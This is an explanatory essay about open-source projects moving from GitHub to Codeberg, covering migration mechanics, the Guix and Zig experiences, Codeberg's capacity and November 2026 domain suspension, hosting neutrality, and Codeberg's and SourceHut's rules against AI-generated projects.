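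A company that earns its money from hosting would suit people who left GitHub over reliability, because it has a reason to keep the site running. It also has no reason to put an AI product in front of people who came to review code. It wouldn't need to charge people who only report bugs, so the fee need not make the cold-start problem worse for contributors. Maintainers would notice the fee, though, because GitHub and Codeberg both host their public projects for free.

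GitHub's own history, which Maganti does not mention, is encouraging here. Chacon recalls that when Google Code was adding support for a rival to Git in 2009, GitHub was still four developers working in cafés. They had a deal with another company for help with hosting costs. They repeatedly considered taking investors' money but declined until 2012, and even then the founders argued over dinner about whether to accept any.

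Maganti doubts whether such a business could survive today. Shared accounts, conventions and discovery become valuable only once a site is large, and better hosting alone will not make it large. A company that grows only as fast as its revenue would also spend a long time too small to offer the social layer that Maganti thinks people need. Maganti leaves this problem open and says only that a real replacement must treat the social layer as its product.

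Maganti's counterexample is Bitbucket, a conventional commercial forge that has existed for almost as long as GitHub but never developed a comparable open-source community. Chacon's essay for GitButler offers some reasons for this that would not necessarily apply to a new company. Bitbucket started later than GitHub, and until 2011 it hosted only projects that used Mercurial, a version-control program that lost out to Git. It was popular with Python developers, but they didn't adopt it as eagerly as Ruby developers adopted GitHub. Bitbucket shows that being conventional and commercial isn't enough, but a company that started with Git and won over one close-knit community might do better.

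### Should everyone be in one place?

Some developers would reject the search for a replacement. *We need to talk about GitHub* argues that any single, central host is "fundamentally at odds with the health and longevity" of open source, including SourceForge, Google Code, Bitbucket and GitLab. On this view, the people disappointed by Codeberg were wrong to want another central host. If one company holds most of the world's open-source projects, its outages interrupt work on all of them at once, and its policy changes affect people who never agreed to them. Moving the projects to a better company would only postpone these problems.

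Ronacher partly agrees, and thinks it is healthy for open source to stop treating one company as the default home of everything. But Ronacher also remembers projects disappearing before GitHub. The Python Package Index, the main catalogue of Python software, still lists some of Ronacher's earliest projects, but the files are gone because they were on a personal server that shut down long ago. GitHub kept even abandoned projects findable, along with the old discussions that explain them. Ronacher would like a public archive with secure funding to do this instead, so that a project's history would survive whatever happened to its host.

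Maganti would probably accept most of the case against a single host, having already said that projects need not all live in one place. The likely reply is the essay's next sentence, "decentralization is not enough on its own". Maganti seems to want forges to work like email, which has thousands of providers. An address from one works with all the others, so nobody has to open a new account to write to a stranger. No such system is in general use for forges. Maganti mentions Forgejo's federation project as a promising attempt, but it is still experimental.

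An archive like Ronacher's would not provide this, since it would preserve old bug reports without making it easier to send new ones. A common protocol would not settle everything either. Email has a common protocol but no directory for finding interesting strangers, and someone would similarly have to run a search page or feed to help people find projects across separate forges. If most people used the same one, its owner could decide which projects they saw. Similar centralization happened with Git, whose designers gave every developer a complete copy of the project, but most developers still chose to meet on one company's website.

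## What happened to projects that moved to Codeberg?

Copying a project from GitHub to Codeberg can take as little as ten minutes. Getting it to work there takes longer, because a forge holds a lot that Git doesn't record. The people who report bugs, send changes or donate money may not follow the project to Codeberg.

### What transfers and what stays behind

| Part of the project | What happens in a move to Codeberg |
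|---|---|
| Git history | The importer copies all of it |
| Issues and pull requests | The importer copies the text, but many links break |
| Releases | They follow once a maintainer turns releases on and pushes the version tags |
| CI instructions | Maintainers adapt or replace them |
| Links from elsewhere | Other people have to update them |
| Stars and followers | They stay on GitHub |
| Contributors' accounts | Each person signs up again |
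| Sponsorship | Donors keep paying through GitHub or set up a new payment |

To import a project into Codeberg, a maintainer fills in a web form with the project's GitHub address and an access token, a code that lets Codeberg read the issues as well as the files. According to rOpenSci, the importer can copy the text of every issue and pull request, but it generally keeps only links to other parts of the same repository. A comment comparing a crash to a bug in another project would keep its text but usually lose its link to that bug.

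The importer copies discussions only when it creates a new repository, and it doesn't copy later changes. Guix-Science, which packages scientific software, already had mirrors on Codeberg when it moved from GitHub, so its maintainers had to delete the mirrors and start again. They also weren't sure how people could continue work on open pull requests.

Zig avoided this by leaving its old issues on GitHub. The Zig Software Foundation numbered new issues on Codeberg from 30000, so a reference to issue 12000 in an old commit is unambiguous. Contributors copy an old issue to Codeberg only if they need to add to it. This saved a lot of work, but people now have to search two sites, and Zig still depends on GitHub to preserve years of discussion.

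A move can also create a little work for other projects. Bitcoin Core, the main Bitcoin software, uses the package manager GNU Guix in its builds. After Guix moved to Codeberg in May 2025, fanquake (2025), in *[28.x] Backport guix* changed five lines in two files of an older Bitcoin Core version to use the new address. The old address redirected to Codeberg, so the change wasn't urgent. Projects leaving GitHub can at least put up a notice there, as the R package `options` does with a welcome page that appears only on GitHub and directs visitors to Codeberg.

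Zig's only stated worry about leaving GitHub was money. GitHub Sponsors was the Zig Software Foundation's largest single source of income in 2024, bringing in more than $170,000, according to besthub.dev. The foundation called this dependence a liability and ended the perks for sponsors, such as having their names on Zig's home page, while it worked on equivalents at Every.org. It was already recommending Every.org before the move, in the notes for its last full release cycle on GitHub. Each donor still has to cancel one payment and set up another, and some will presumably never do so.

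Forgejo made some of this easier in version 17, released on 15 October (Forgejo, 2026). It added a "Donate" button that reads `FUNDING.yml`, the file where many GitHub projects already list ways to donate. It also changed how it handles some links in project documents that previously pointed to the wrong place after a move.

### Rebuilding CI

Maintainers can't easily predict how much of their CI will work on Codeberg. Forgejo reads the same kind of instruction file as GitHub, but these files usually rely on "actions", ready-made steps for tasks like downloading the code or installing Python. *Which of your GitHub Actions survive a move to Codeberg* (Iain, 2026) tested the 30 most widely used actions on Forgejo 17 on 20 November 2026, using the same system image as Codeberg's CI machines. Eleven worked unchanged, seven needed a longer address, and twelve needed something else.

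Most of the failures occurred because GitHub and Forgejo look up short action names in different places. GitHub looks for `actions/checkout` among its own repositories, while Forgejo looks in a collection that its administrators maintain by hand, which had only 18 of the 30 actions. Writing out the full GitHub address fixed seven of the missing twelve.

Other actions failed because they depend on GitHub. The actions that pass files from one job to another check the server's name and won't run elsewhere, though Forgejo offers modified copies that work. Three actions publish a website through GitHub Pages, which Forgejo doesn't support, so a maintainer has to set up Codeberg's separate service. Three more need Docker, a program that packages software with everything it needs to run, but Codeberg's machines don't provide it in the form they require. One action reported success without doing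 anything, which is worse than an error because a maintainer might not notice for weeks.

A small Python library that uses CI only to run its tests may need no changes, while a project that also uses it to build Docker images and publish its manual could need several days of work. Codeberg's image is Linux-based, so a program that needs testing on Windows or macOS would probably need machines from elsewhere.

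### Guix's year on Codeberg

Guix, a package manager and Linux distribution, has more than 400 code contributors each year. It had never used GitHub as its main host. For over a decade, its code was on Savannah, the GNU project's hosting site, and people sent bug reports and patches by email. Its move is therefore better evidence of whether contributors like working on a forge than of what a project loses by leaving GitHub.

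*One year with Codeberg* (Courtès, 2026) explains that Guix had good reasons to keep using email. Regular contributors worked quickly that way, often from the text editor Emacs. Guix's bug tracker was a few hundred lines of code, while Forgejo is much bigger and depends on hundreds of other packages. Contributors had also built tools around email, including a service that automatically built the packages affected by each set of patches.

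Many contributors described email as a hindrance in GNU Guix's *Guix User and Contributor Survey 2024*, which had 943 full responses, 355 of them from current or former contributors. But email wasn't necessarily the main problem, and Guix still had to find people to review pull requests on Codeberg. One participant in the later debate pointed out that only 9% of contributors thought pull requests would lead them to contribute more, while 20% wanted quicker reviews.

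Guix has no single leader who could decide whether to move to Codeberg, so it used a new procedure for collective decisions. Anyone who opposed a proposal had to explain what they needed and suggest changes. Participants could then support, accept or disapprove of the final text. In February 2025, Courtès, in *[GCD] Migrating repositories, issues, and patches to Codeberg*, proposed the move and encouraged reluctant contributors to try a trivial change on Codeberg first. Two thirds of Guix's team members took part in two months of discussion. Of these, 72% supported the final proposal, 28% accepted it, and nobody disapproved. The choice of a non-profit host running free software caused little argument.

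Guix moved its main repository to Codeberg on 25 May 2025 and kept the old one as a mirror. It continued to accept patches and bug reports by email until the end of the year, which gave contributors time to switch. Those who disliked working in a browser could use improved Emacs tools for Forgejo or open pull requests directly from Git.

The biggest problem was continuous integration (CI). Nobody had adapted the service that built emailed patches, so for several months reviewers had to check for themselves that a pull request wouldn't break anything. Courtès called this unsustainable. In September 2025, Guix set up a replacement using Cuirass, its own CI software. The new service builds packages for only one type of processor, fewer than the old one, but newcomers now see immediately whether their change builds. Courtès blamed the remaining limits on both Cuirass and scarce computing resources.

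Otherwise Courtès was happy with the move. He reported few surprises and said Codeberg's downtime was "usually short and clearly communicated". But in GNU Guix's *IRC channel logs* (2026) from the same month, one user complained that Codeberg seemed to be down whenever they wanted to use it, and another took the outages as a sign that Guix should run its own forge.

It is harder to tell whether the move attracted contributors. One count of Guix's authors rose from 104 to 142 from one month to the next, while the project was still accepting emailed patches. But the busiest authors would probably have contributed anyway, and much of their work had reached Guix without going through Codeberg. The count also included each combination of name and email address as a separate person, so at least one contributor appeared twice.

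By moving, Guix gave up the advantage of accepting patches from anyone with an email address. Newcomers now need a Codeberg account. Its members evidently thought a familiar way of working was worth the extra sign-up. In terms of Maganti's social layer, they gained shared conventions but lost the use of email addresses, which are even more widely shared than GitHub accounts.

### Zig and Gentoo since their moves

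Zig did move from GitHub, and it publishes the number of contributors to each release. The figures below come from its notes for three releases, the oldest being the Zig Software Foundation's *0.12.0 Release Notes*.

| Zig release | Main host during the work | Length of cycle | Contributors | Commits | Commits per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12.0 | GitHub | 8 months | 268 | 3,688 | 461 |
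| 0.15 | GitHub | 5 months | 162 | 647 | 129 |
| 0.16.0 | GitHub, then Codeberg | 8 months | 244 | 1,183 | 148 |

Zig 0.16.0 came out in April 2026, nearly five months after the move. It had 68% fewer commits than 0.12.0, which also had an eight-month cycle, but only 9% fewer contributors. The pace of commits had already dropped before Zig left GitHub, and it rose slightly in the cycle that included the move.

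Zig's CI has clearly improved. Zig left GitHub because CI jobs were piling up without being run, and for 0.16.0 the Zig Software Foundation reported testing Zig directly on eight more combinations of processor and operating system. The move to Codeberg accounts for only part of the improvement, because IBM and OSUOSL, a university lab that supports open-source projects, provided some of the hardware. Zig's experience suggests that a project with its own machines can have good CI on Codeberg, but it is little help to a maintainer who relied on GitHub's free machines.

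Zig does not seem to be having second thoughts. Its home page sends people to Codeberg for code, issues and proposals.

Gentoo made a smaller change. It added a Codeberg mirror but still accepted contributions through GitHub, so contributors didn't need a Codeberg account.

Gentoo's review of 2025 provides a baseline from before the move. According to the copy on Slashdot, commits to Gentoo's main repository fell 9%, from 123,942 in 2024 to 112,927 in 2025. People might well have blamed Codeberg if the same drop had come a year later. The first annual review to cover the new mirror should appear in early 2027.

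### Did they lose contributors?

These cases are evidence that a project can leave GitHub without losing most of the people who write its code. Zig's first release after leaving had 244 contributors, but some of them may have contributed only in the three months or so before the move. Even a large loss of newcomers could also be hard to see in that total.

A move could halve a project's one-time contributors, and the drop in total contributors could still look like ordinary variation. Suppose a project receives changes from 200 regular and 50 one-time contributors in each release cycle. Halving the one-time contributors reduces the total from 250 to 225, or by 10%. That is about the size of the difference between Zig's two eight-month cycles, and of Gentoo's drop in a year when it hadn't moved.

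Release notes also count only people whose changes a maintainer accepted, so they leave out people who would have reported a crash on GitHub but didn't want another account. *GitHub has alternatives, but no replacement* is most concerned about these people, because they have no particular loyalty to the project.

Zig and Guix were also better placed to move than most projects. Both already had large communities, and Guix spent months making sure its community would accept the change. The Zig Software Foundation pays a small number of core contributors, who are unlikely to quit over a change of host. Several Forgejo contributors and Codeberg volunteers helped Zig migrate, which they would struggle to do for every hobby project. Projects that expect to lose people by moving probably stay on GitHub, so those that move are likely to be the ones at least risk of losing them.

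A fairer test would compare projects that moved with similar ones that stayed, counting first-time contributors and bug reports each month. Even without that comparison, an established project has some reason to think its regular contributors will follow it to Codeberg, but a new project with two maintainers and no audience can't infer much from Zig's move.

### Keeping a copy on both hosts

A project can use other hosts without leaving GitHub. rOpenSci runs much of its work on GitHub, including peer review of scientific software, and said in 2025 that it had no immediate plans to migrate. It also keeps accounts on Codeberg and GitLab, and helps members who want to mirror their packages there.

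Mirroring works best when maintainers accept changes in only one repository and push them from there to the copies. If people can also change a copy, the two histories may diverge, and forcing them to match can erase someone's commits. Codeberg can update a GitHub mirror automatically after every push. GitHub has no built-in way to push to a mirror on Codeberg, so rOpenSci uses a short CI script to copy its `osmdata` package to both Codeberg and GitLab.

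A mirror takes little effort and protects against losing access to the code. If GitHub is down for an afternoon, users can still download the latest version from a mirror on Codeberg, and a maintainer can publish an urgent fix there. A project that has moved to Codeberg can keep a mirror on GitHub so that people who search only GitHub can still find it.

But a mirror doesn't keep the discussions up to date. Issues and reviews written after the import stay on the host where people wrote them, and rOpenSci warns that the tools for copying them continuously are probably fragile. During an outage, maintainers would have the code but not the later reviews of it. To add issues to a code-only mirror, a maintainer would have to delete it and import everything again, which works only while GitHub is available. People who expect to leave suddenly should therefore back up their issues separately.

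Having two copies of a project can also confuse people. In February 2026, a user in the GNU Guix chat noticed that Guix-Science was still active on GitHub months after its main repositories had moved, and that one large package collection existed only there. The user asked whether they were supposed to keep using both. rOpenSci recommends a note at the top of each project's front page identifying the main copy and whether anyone will answer issues on the others.

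## Can a host with a mission also be the main destination?

Codeberg hosts Zig, Guix and Gentoo, but most of the projects that want to leave GitHub may not be able to follow them. Codeberg would have to be willing to accept them and have enough server capacity and volunteers to support them. Even then, if much of open source relied on Codeberg, developers could reasonably object to it choosing which lawful projects to host.

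### Does Codeberg want the job?

In the preamble to Codeberg's *Bylaws*, dated September 2018, the founders complain that millions of volunteers create free software and then hand control of it to commercial platforms, mostly under US law. They wanted free software developers to have a non-profit platform that was itself free. On its page at the donation site Liberapay, Codeberg recalls what became of SourceForge and says "we need to break the circle and avoid history repeating".

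Under its bylaws, Codeberg's purpose is to promote the creation, collection, distribution and preservation of free software and other free content, so that people have equal access to knowledge and education. The bylaws don't limit this to code that people wrote by hand, so someone who had read only them could fairly have expected Codeberg to host all free software. In July 2026 Codeberg described a narrower aim when it said it wanted to "center on human collaboration", since a program can be free software without anyone having collaborated on it. Codeberg has to choose which parts of its very broad purpose to spend its limited money on, so the ban doesn't contradict the bylaws, but the people it disappointed had reason to think Codeberg was for them.

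On the other hand, Codeberg has never seemed to want everyone in one place. In *How blocklists prevent the internet to be decentralized and safe*, it imagines an internet "again formed by many small public instances". The association pays people to review and maintain the Forgejo code that would link separate forges. In a June 2025 newsletter, Codeberg was pleased that the Linux distribution Fedora had chosen Forgejo, even though Fedora would run it on its own servers rather than use Codeberg.

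Codeberg's politics also help fund it. In February 2025, people posted floods of abuse in the issue trackers of projects that advocate tolerance and equal rights. Codeberg replied in *We stay strong against hate and hatred* that "fighting hate and far-right forces is important to us". Its membership grew a lot early that year, partly because people joined to support it after the attacks. If Codeberg gave up its politics to suit everyone, it might lose some of the members who fund it.

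Codeberg therefore wants free software off commercial platforms, but it would be content for much of it to go somewhere else.

### Two part-time employees and three servers

In late 2025 Codeberg had two part-time employees. One looked after the servers and wrote software, and the other had joined that September to help with administration. Volunteers do much of the remaining work. The ones who answer messages on Codeberg's main social media account warn that they are active only a few hours a week.

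The site ran on three servers, in rack space provided by another Berlin association. One server had been running on a single processor because its second socket was damaged. Codeberg replaced that server with a donated Dell that had more than twice the memory, and moved the old memory into another server. It was also considering running CI on old servers using solar power when the sun was out, and on Apple laptops with broken screens or keyboards.

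Codeberg could rent cloud servers instead, which it admits might be easier to maintain. But it doesn't want donors' money to go to the large technology companies it is trying to offer an alternative to, and it likes being able to "hold the data in our hands". It prefers used hardware partly for environmental reasons.

This is admirably cheap, but it leaves little in reserve. In the first half of 2025, a drive kept disappearing from Codeberg's main server. Administrators replaced it with one from a different manufacturer, but that disappeared too within days, and they had to rush some services onto other machines. Later that year, the database suddenly slowed down every few days, and they usually had to restart Forgejo to clear the backlog. The database already ran on all three servers by then, but Forgejo did not, and in June Codeberg was still working out how to run several copies of it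 together safely.

Codeberg spent about €300 in 2019. By the time it published its first budget, for 2026, it had 1,691 paying members and many other donors. It was proud of having no large sponsor, investor or customer who could influence its direction. If every member paid the standard minimum of €24, fees would come to about €41,000 a year. This is only a rough guide to the scale of Codeberg's income, because some members pay a reduced fee of €12, others pay more than the minimum, and donations are extra.

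Higher hardware prices matter a lot at that scale. Buying the drive that rose from €700 to €3,700 used to take 29 minimum fees and now takes 154.

### What would 1% of GitHub need?

To be the main destination, Codeberg would have to grow many times over, since even one per cent of GitHub would be several times its size. GitHub's 630 million repositories include private ones. If roughly half are public, one per cent of the public ones would be 3.15 million, more than six times the number Codeberg had in April 2026. One per cent of GitHub's accounts would be 1.8 million, nine times as many as Codeberg had in late 2025.

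The storage needed depends on the average repository size, including any packages and releases. The table assumes Codeberg would keep three copies of everything, one on each server, and that the €3,700 drive holds 8 TB, like the drives Codeberg bought in 2025.

| Average size per repository | Total data | Drives for three copies | Cost at €700 each | Cost at €3,700 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 MB | 16 TB | 6 | €4,200 | €22,200 |
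| 20 MB | 63 TB | 24 | €16,800 | €88,800 |
| 100 MB | 315 TB | 119 | €83,300 | €440,300 |

In the middle case, the drives alone would cost more than two years of minimum membership fees, compared with about five months at the old price. A fundraising campaign might cover that. The bottom row would be far beyond Codeberg's means, but it is conceivable. Codeberg announced storage quotas in 2025 but left them at "unlimited" after finding that many accounts used much more space than expected, largely for packages and container images such as Docker's.

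CI would be harder. GitHub said in 2025 that people used Actions for 3 billion minutes a month. One per cent of that is 30 million minutes, or nearly 700 jobs running around the clock. Even if half of those were for private repositories, the remaining 350 would be a lot for an association that wants to test code on broken laptops. Codeberg already tells projects to ask before they use large amounts of CI, so many newcomers would have to provide their own machines, as Kord Extensions and Zig did.

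Moderators would also have 60 extra cases a day if one in a thousand of the 1.8 million new accounts needed their attention each month. During the attacks of February 2025, they often removed abuse within half an hour, but some of it stayed up longer because there weren't enough people to handle it.

Malware can cause trouble for every project on the site. Codeberg estimates that someone emails its abuse address in only 1% of the malware cases it handles. In the rest, it finds out when users complain that they can't connect, because blocklist maintainers have already blocked codeberg.org without telling Codeberg. More projects would presumably mean more malware, and the site would be blocked more often.

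Growth would also bring in money. Codeberg had about six members for every thousand accounts in late 2025. If the new users became members at the same rate and paid €24 each, they would add about €260,000 a year, enough to buy the drives in the middle case and pay several part-time staff. However, people who left GitHub only because it kept breaking may be less willing to join an association, and Codeberg would have to buy much of the hardware before the new users arrived. It could probably carry several times its present load if it grew over a few years, but a sudden exodus from GitHub would overwhelm it.

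### The morning codeberg.org disappeared

Codeberg's most serious recent failure involved the domain name system (DNS), not its servers. DNS translates a name such as codeberg.org into the numeric address of a server. Codeberg.org disappeared from DNS at 05:53 UTC on 18 November 2026, according to *Doména codeberg.org zmizela z DNS* (Netolish, 2026), a short item on a Czech news site.

Codeberg had registered its name through NameSilo, an American domain registrar, which had put the domain on "clientHold", a status that keeps a name out of DNS. Browsers couldn't find Codeberg's servers, even if the servers were running. Linuxiac's *Codeberg Domain Suspended by NameSilo, Disrupting Open-Source Projects* (2026) explains that developers couldn't clone, fetch or push either, because Git looks up the same name. Forgejo, the software that runs Codeberg, keeps its code there, so its developers were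 cut off from it too.

At 08:13 UTC, Codeberg (2026) posted that its domain had "entirely disappeared from our account" at NameSilo. Its administrators didn't know why at first, and they found no suspicious logins. Codeberg had paid for the domain until July 2028 and had received no email about a problem, according to OpenNET's Russian news report *Домен Git-хостинга Codeberg заблокирован регистратором* (2026). NameSilo later confirmed the suspension and passed the case to its abuse team, according to an update that the cryptographer Gagliardoni (2026) quoted that morning.

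Codeberg also owns codeberg.eu and had hoped to use it as a workaround, but soon gave up. Forgejo didn't properly support running one site under two domains. Security keys registered for two-factor authentication on one domain wouldn't have worked on the other. The second domain would also have caused problems with search engines, and every developer would have had to change the address stored in their copies of each project. Linuxiac reports that Codeberg considered a reliable second domain too much work to finish in a few hours. Codeberg could still post updates through a status page on codeberg.eu and an account on somebody else's Mastodon server.

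Codeberg announced that the domain was back at about 11:24 UTC, five and a half hours after it had disappeared. Some people had to wait longer because DNS servers cache old answers for a while. OpenNET noted that there was still no official explanation. Two days later, heise online's *GitHub-Alternative gesperrt* (2026) reported that the reason was apparently an email from the United States.

An email from the United States could be a complaint from a company, a warning from a security firm or a request from an official. A mistaken malware report would be a reason to choose a more careful registrar, but political pressure would be far more worrying and harder to escape. Neither Linuxiac nor OpenNET connected the suspension with the ban on AI-generated projects, and Linuxiac found no reports that anyone had broken into Codeberg's systems.

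GitHub has had longer incidents. Its Actions failure on 6 August lasted nearly eleven hours, though most of the site kept working, whereas Codeberg lost its website and Git access together. One morning's outage isn't enough to show which host is more reliable, but spending more on drives or staff would not have prevented Codeberg's. Its bylaws say that it avoids depending on external and proprietary services to protect its independence. Yet even though Codeberg had bought its own disks, an American company could still make the whole site unreachable.

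The free-speech organisation ARTICLE 19 (2026) compares suspending a whole domain to "damming a river to catch a few fish". If the complaint was about one repository, more than 300,000 others went offline with it. Suspending the domain of a host that served most of open source would take even more offline.

Other projects began to reconsider their own domains. That evening, Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data transfer program curl, pointed out in *A separate curl backup domain?* that curl also relied on one domain and one registrar, and asked whether it should have a second of each. Gagliardoni went further and decided to abandon .org and .net for national domains such as Switzerland's .ch. Moving to a national domain only replaces one country's law with another's, so a tested backup domain under a different registrar seems more useful. Codeberg does not seem to have announced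 a backup domain or a change of registrar since.

A backup domain wouldn't help against every kind of American pressure. *Es ist immer noch viel zu still* (Roth, 2026) describes the closure of NoBlogs, a non-commercial blogging platform where Anne Roth had started a blog 19 years earlier. It shut down after the United States designated Autistici/Inventati, the technology collective behind it, as terrorist. Gagliardoni mentioned that case alongside Codeberg's, but Codeberg's was much less severe because it got its domain name back the same day.

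### Should a main host be neutral?

Ronacher wants code hosting to be "predictable and reasonably neutral" and doesn't need it to be democratic. Ronacher accepts that Codeberg is entitled to run its site as it likes and that its members followed a proper process, but objects that a vote can't show whether a decision is good for the people who already depend on the site, and that "a majority can still decide that certain projects and people no longer belong".

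That argument is stronger for a main host than for a small one. A project turned away by a forge with a few thousand projects can move to any of a dozen others and lose little. But if nearly all contributors have their accounts on one forge, a project excluded from it loses most of the bug reports and patches it might have had. GitHub is in that position today, so Codeberg's ban does much less damage than the same rule would on GitHub.

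Supporters of the ban can reply that Codeberg's members fund it and its volunteers run it, so they may choose whom they serve. Mastodon, a social network made up of thousands of separate servers, works this way. The people who run each server decide who and what to accept, and few people think a server for birdwatchers has to host arguments about football.

The comparison is good up to a point. A Mastodon user who dislikes a server's rules can move to another, keep most of their followers, and still talk to friends on the old server. Forges don't work together like that yet, so a project that leaves Codeberg has to ask its contributors to sign up again. A host's freedom to choose its users is easier to defend when they can leave easily. Codeberg is at least helping to make leaving easier by funding work on federation.

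Ronacher also combines two demands, neutrality and predictability, that a host can meet separately. If Codeberg had said from the start that it would never accept mostly AI-generated projects, it would not have been neutral, but nobody could have complained that the rules changed. A host that accepted every lawful project but altered its storage limits each month would be neutral but unpredictable. Someone whose code is mostly generated needs neutrality, while Zig's developers mainly need predictability, because the present rules suit them well and they would suffer only if new ones didn't.

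A mission-driven host can be a good main destination for projects that share its mission, as long as they can rely on it not to change its mind. But if it became the default for all of open source, it would have to either exclude people who have nowhere comparable to go or weaken the mission its donors are paying for.

### Could the members change the rules again?

Members could change the terms of use quite easily, since under the bylaws the assembly approves them by simple majority. Changing the bylaws takes two thirds of the recorded votes, and the full text of the change must go out with the invitation, at least six weeks before the assembly. Members can propose other changes up to two weeks before the assembly, or later if the assembly agrees to consider them.

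In 2025 the members relaxed Codeberg's licence rules so that writers and artists could use the site without technically breaking them. But within a year they had excluded two more kinds of project, and the wording about content that harms Codeberg's reputation could be used to exclude a third.

A small group could swing the next vote. A tied vote counts as a rejection, so another 214 votes against the AI ban would have defeated it. At the standard €24 each, 214 new memberships would have cost €5,136. This gives disappointed developers some hope, but a determined campaign could also push through something that most current members oppose. The Executive Board can reject membership applications without giving a reason, which offers some protection, though rejected applicants can appeal to the assembly. The 144 members who voted against the ban also don't have to wait for the next annual meeting,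 because any 100 members can demand an extraordinary assembly.

#### Longer notice

The simplest remedy would be to delay new restrictions for existing projects. If Codeberg promised to wait twelve months after a vote before enforcing it, maintainers would have time to finish a release, warn contributors and move. Codeberg already tells owners that they needn't leave right away, so a fixed period would be a small change. GitHub gave its users only 30 days' notice before it started training AI on Copilot data.

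Advance notice makes a host more predictable but not more neutral, because a banned project still has to leave. Notice also wouldn't suit emergencies, such as a new kind of spam, so Codeberg would need an exception for those, and people would argue about what counted as an emergency.

#### A charter

Members could also write some promises into the bylaws, where changing them would take two thirds of the votes. Ronacher seems to want something like this when he complains about a democratic host "without a clear constitution". But a two-thirds rule wouldn't have stopped the AI ban. The ban got 71% of the yes and no votes, or 69% with abstentions included, so blocking it would have taken a higher threshold, such as three quarters.

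Such a high threshold would also make mistakes hard to undo. If Codeberg had promised in 2018 to accept all free software whatever it cost to host, a quarter of voters could now force everyone else to pay for thousands of ghost projects. A charter that protected procedure might work better, guaranteeing a year's notice, a right of appeal and working export tools while leaving members free to decide what the site is for.

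#### More voters

Codeberg could give votes to its users, most of whom aren't members. The people affected by a rule would then have more say in it, and a few hundred extra voters would have less influence on the result. But anyone can open an account, and one person can open many, so Codeberg would have to limit voting to people with, say, a year of real contributions. Apart from the fee, that is close to what active membership already means.

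A wider vote might well have approved the ban too, perhaps by an even larger margin, because Codeberg had attracted many developers who dislike AI long before the ban. More voters would have given the decision more legitimacy, but the ban would still have excluded mostly AI-generated projects.

Of the three, longer notice would most help a project that is deciding whether to move to Codeberg now. Its maintainers wouldn't have to guess how members will vote in 2030, because they would know they had a year to leave.

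### How neutral is GitHub?

GitHub's users have no vote at all, and it hasn't always been neutral either. Most of the well-known cases involve American law.

In July 2019 GitHub restricted accounts in Iran, Syria, Cuba, North Korea and Crimea because of US sanctions. Developers there could still use public repositories but lost access to private ones and paid services, even though they had broken none of GitHub's rules. GitHub lobbied for an exemption, and in January 2021 it announced that it had obtained a US licence to offer its full service in Iran.

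GitHub has also removed projects under legal pressure and later restored them. In October 2020 it took down youtube-dl, a popular program for downloading videos, after a legal notice from the Recording Industry Association of America. It restored the project the next month after concluding that the program did not break the law, and set up a $1 million fund to help developers fight such claims. In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from. GitHub took down its code and suspended several of its developers, then restored the code in September after the Treasury clarified that publishing it was legal.

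GitHub also has rules, including bans on harassment, spam and using the site to run live malware attacks. It sometimes enforces them in ways that baffle the people affected. In *GitHub Suspended Me. Turns Out, That Was Fine*, Nitish, who maintains a program called Ultimate Media Downloader, recalls opening GitHub in March 2026 to push a commit and finding the account suspended. One person's story can't show how often this happens or whether GitHub had good grounds, but it shows how abruptly a maintainer can lose access.

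Even so, GitHub is closer than Codeberg to what Ronacher wants. It has usually removed open-source projects one at a time, because of a law or a legal threat, and it reversed itself in the most famous cases. Codeberg, by contrast, has excluded a whole category of lawful projects because its members thought they didn't belong. GitHub accepts code whether a person or an AI wrote it. It does so out of commercial interest rather than principle, since it sells Copilot, but a commercial interest in hosting everyone's code can be fairly dependable.

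Moving a project to Codeberg in Berlin doesn't put it out of reach of American law either, as users found out in November when NameSilo suspended the domain. Codeberg can decide under German law how to respond to a complaint about one repository, but it had no such choice about the suspension.

### Leaving AI rules to each project

A host could also take no position on AI and let each project make its own rules. The game engine Godot, for example, limits newcomers and bans vibe coding.

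Godot's maintainers want new contributors to become future maintainers, an aim that a participant in *Changes to Godot Contribution Policies*, a thread on Godot's forum, thought many people had missed. When an experienced developer spends an hour explaining what is wrong with a patch, it serves that aim if the contributor learns something and returns with a better patch, but not if they paste the comments into an LLM and send back the output. The same participant noted that Zig bans LLM contributions for much the same reason. On this view, it hardly matters whether generated code can be detected or even whether it is good.

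This is very close to what Codeberg means by human collaboration, and a project can pursue it better than a host can. Godot's maintainers know their code, meet their contributors and can judge whether somebody is learning. If the rule doesn't work, they can change it without affecting other projects. Project rules would therefore achieve Codeberg's aim of protecting volunteer reviewers, and much of its aim of restoring trust between contributors. Maintainers worried about copyright could also refuse generated code.

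The forum thread also shows a limit of such rules. Several people wanted Godot to extend its policy to its asset store, where developers share add-ons for the engine. One had the impression that many LLM-made add-ons had appeared there since the release of Godot 4.7. Godot can protect its own code, but add-on developers review their own work and can accept as much generated code as they like. The new store does ask them to disclose their use of AI.

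Codeberg has the asset store's problem on a larger scale. The owner of a ghost project won't adopt a policy against ghost projects. Rules set by individual projects wouldn't limit the storage and CI that ghost projects use, or the small generated programs that nobody will look at again. Visitors still couldn't tell which projects a person understands, unless the host made every owner say whether someone does. Members also couldn't use project rules to express what they collectively want Codeberg to be for, which they evidently cared about a great deal.

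A host could address most of these gaps with limits on storage and CI, labels on mostly generated projects, and action against users who ignore a project's own AI policy, which Codeberg's informal guidelines already hint at. A forge with those rules could serve both Godot's strict maintainers and a careful developer whose agent writes 80% of the code. It would still host a lot of unmaintained generated software, which Codeberg's members voted not to have on their site even if hosting it cost nothing.

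## Where can the projects that Codeberg excludes go?

A developer whose project is mostly AI-written, or who can't tell whether it is, needs a host with a more lenient rule than Codeberg's. There are five other things to compare: whether contributors already have accounts there, whether they would find the workflow familiar, whether strangers could come across the project, how reliable the site is, and who pays for it. SourceHut, the other well-known mission-driven host, does better than Codeberg on some of these, but its rule on AI is even stricter.

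### SourceHut's rule

In August 2026, a few weeks after Codeberg's vote, SourceHut announced that it would prohibit "original content written with or which facilitates the use of LLMs". The rule took effect for new projects on 10 September, after two weeks' notice. It covers artwork, tickets and emails as well as code. Unlike Codeberg's ban, it isn't limited to projects that are mostly AI-generated, so a project breaks the rule if an agent writes even one function.

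SourceHut has now adopted the kind of harsher rule that Ronacher had thought would probably be better than Codeberg's vague one. Nobody has to work out what percentage of a project is AI-generated, but the rule excludes far more people than Codeberg's does, presumably including Ronacher.

It also excludes programs that have generative AI features or directly help people use generative AI, even if they were written entirely by hand. For example, it would exclude a hand-written chat client for an LLM, which Codeberg's clause would allow.

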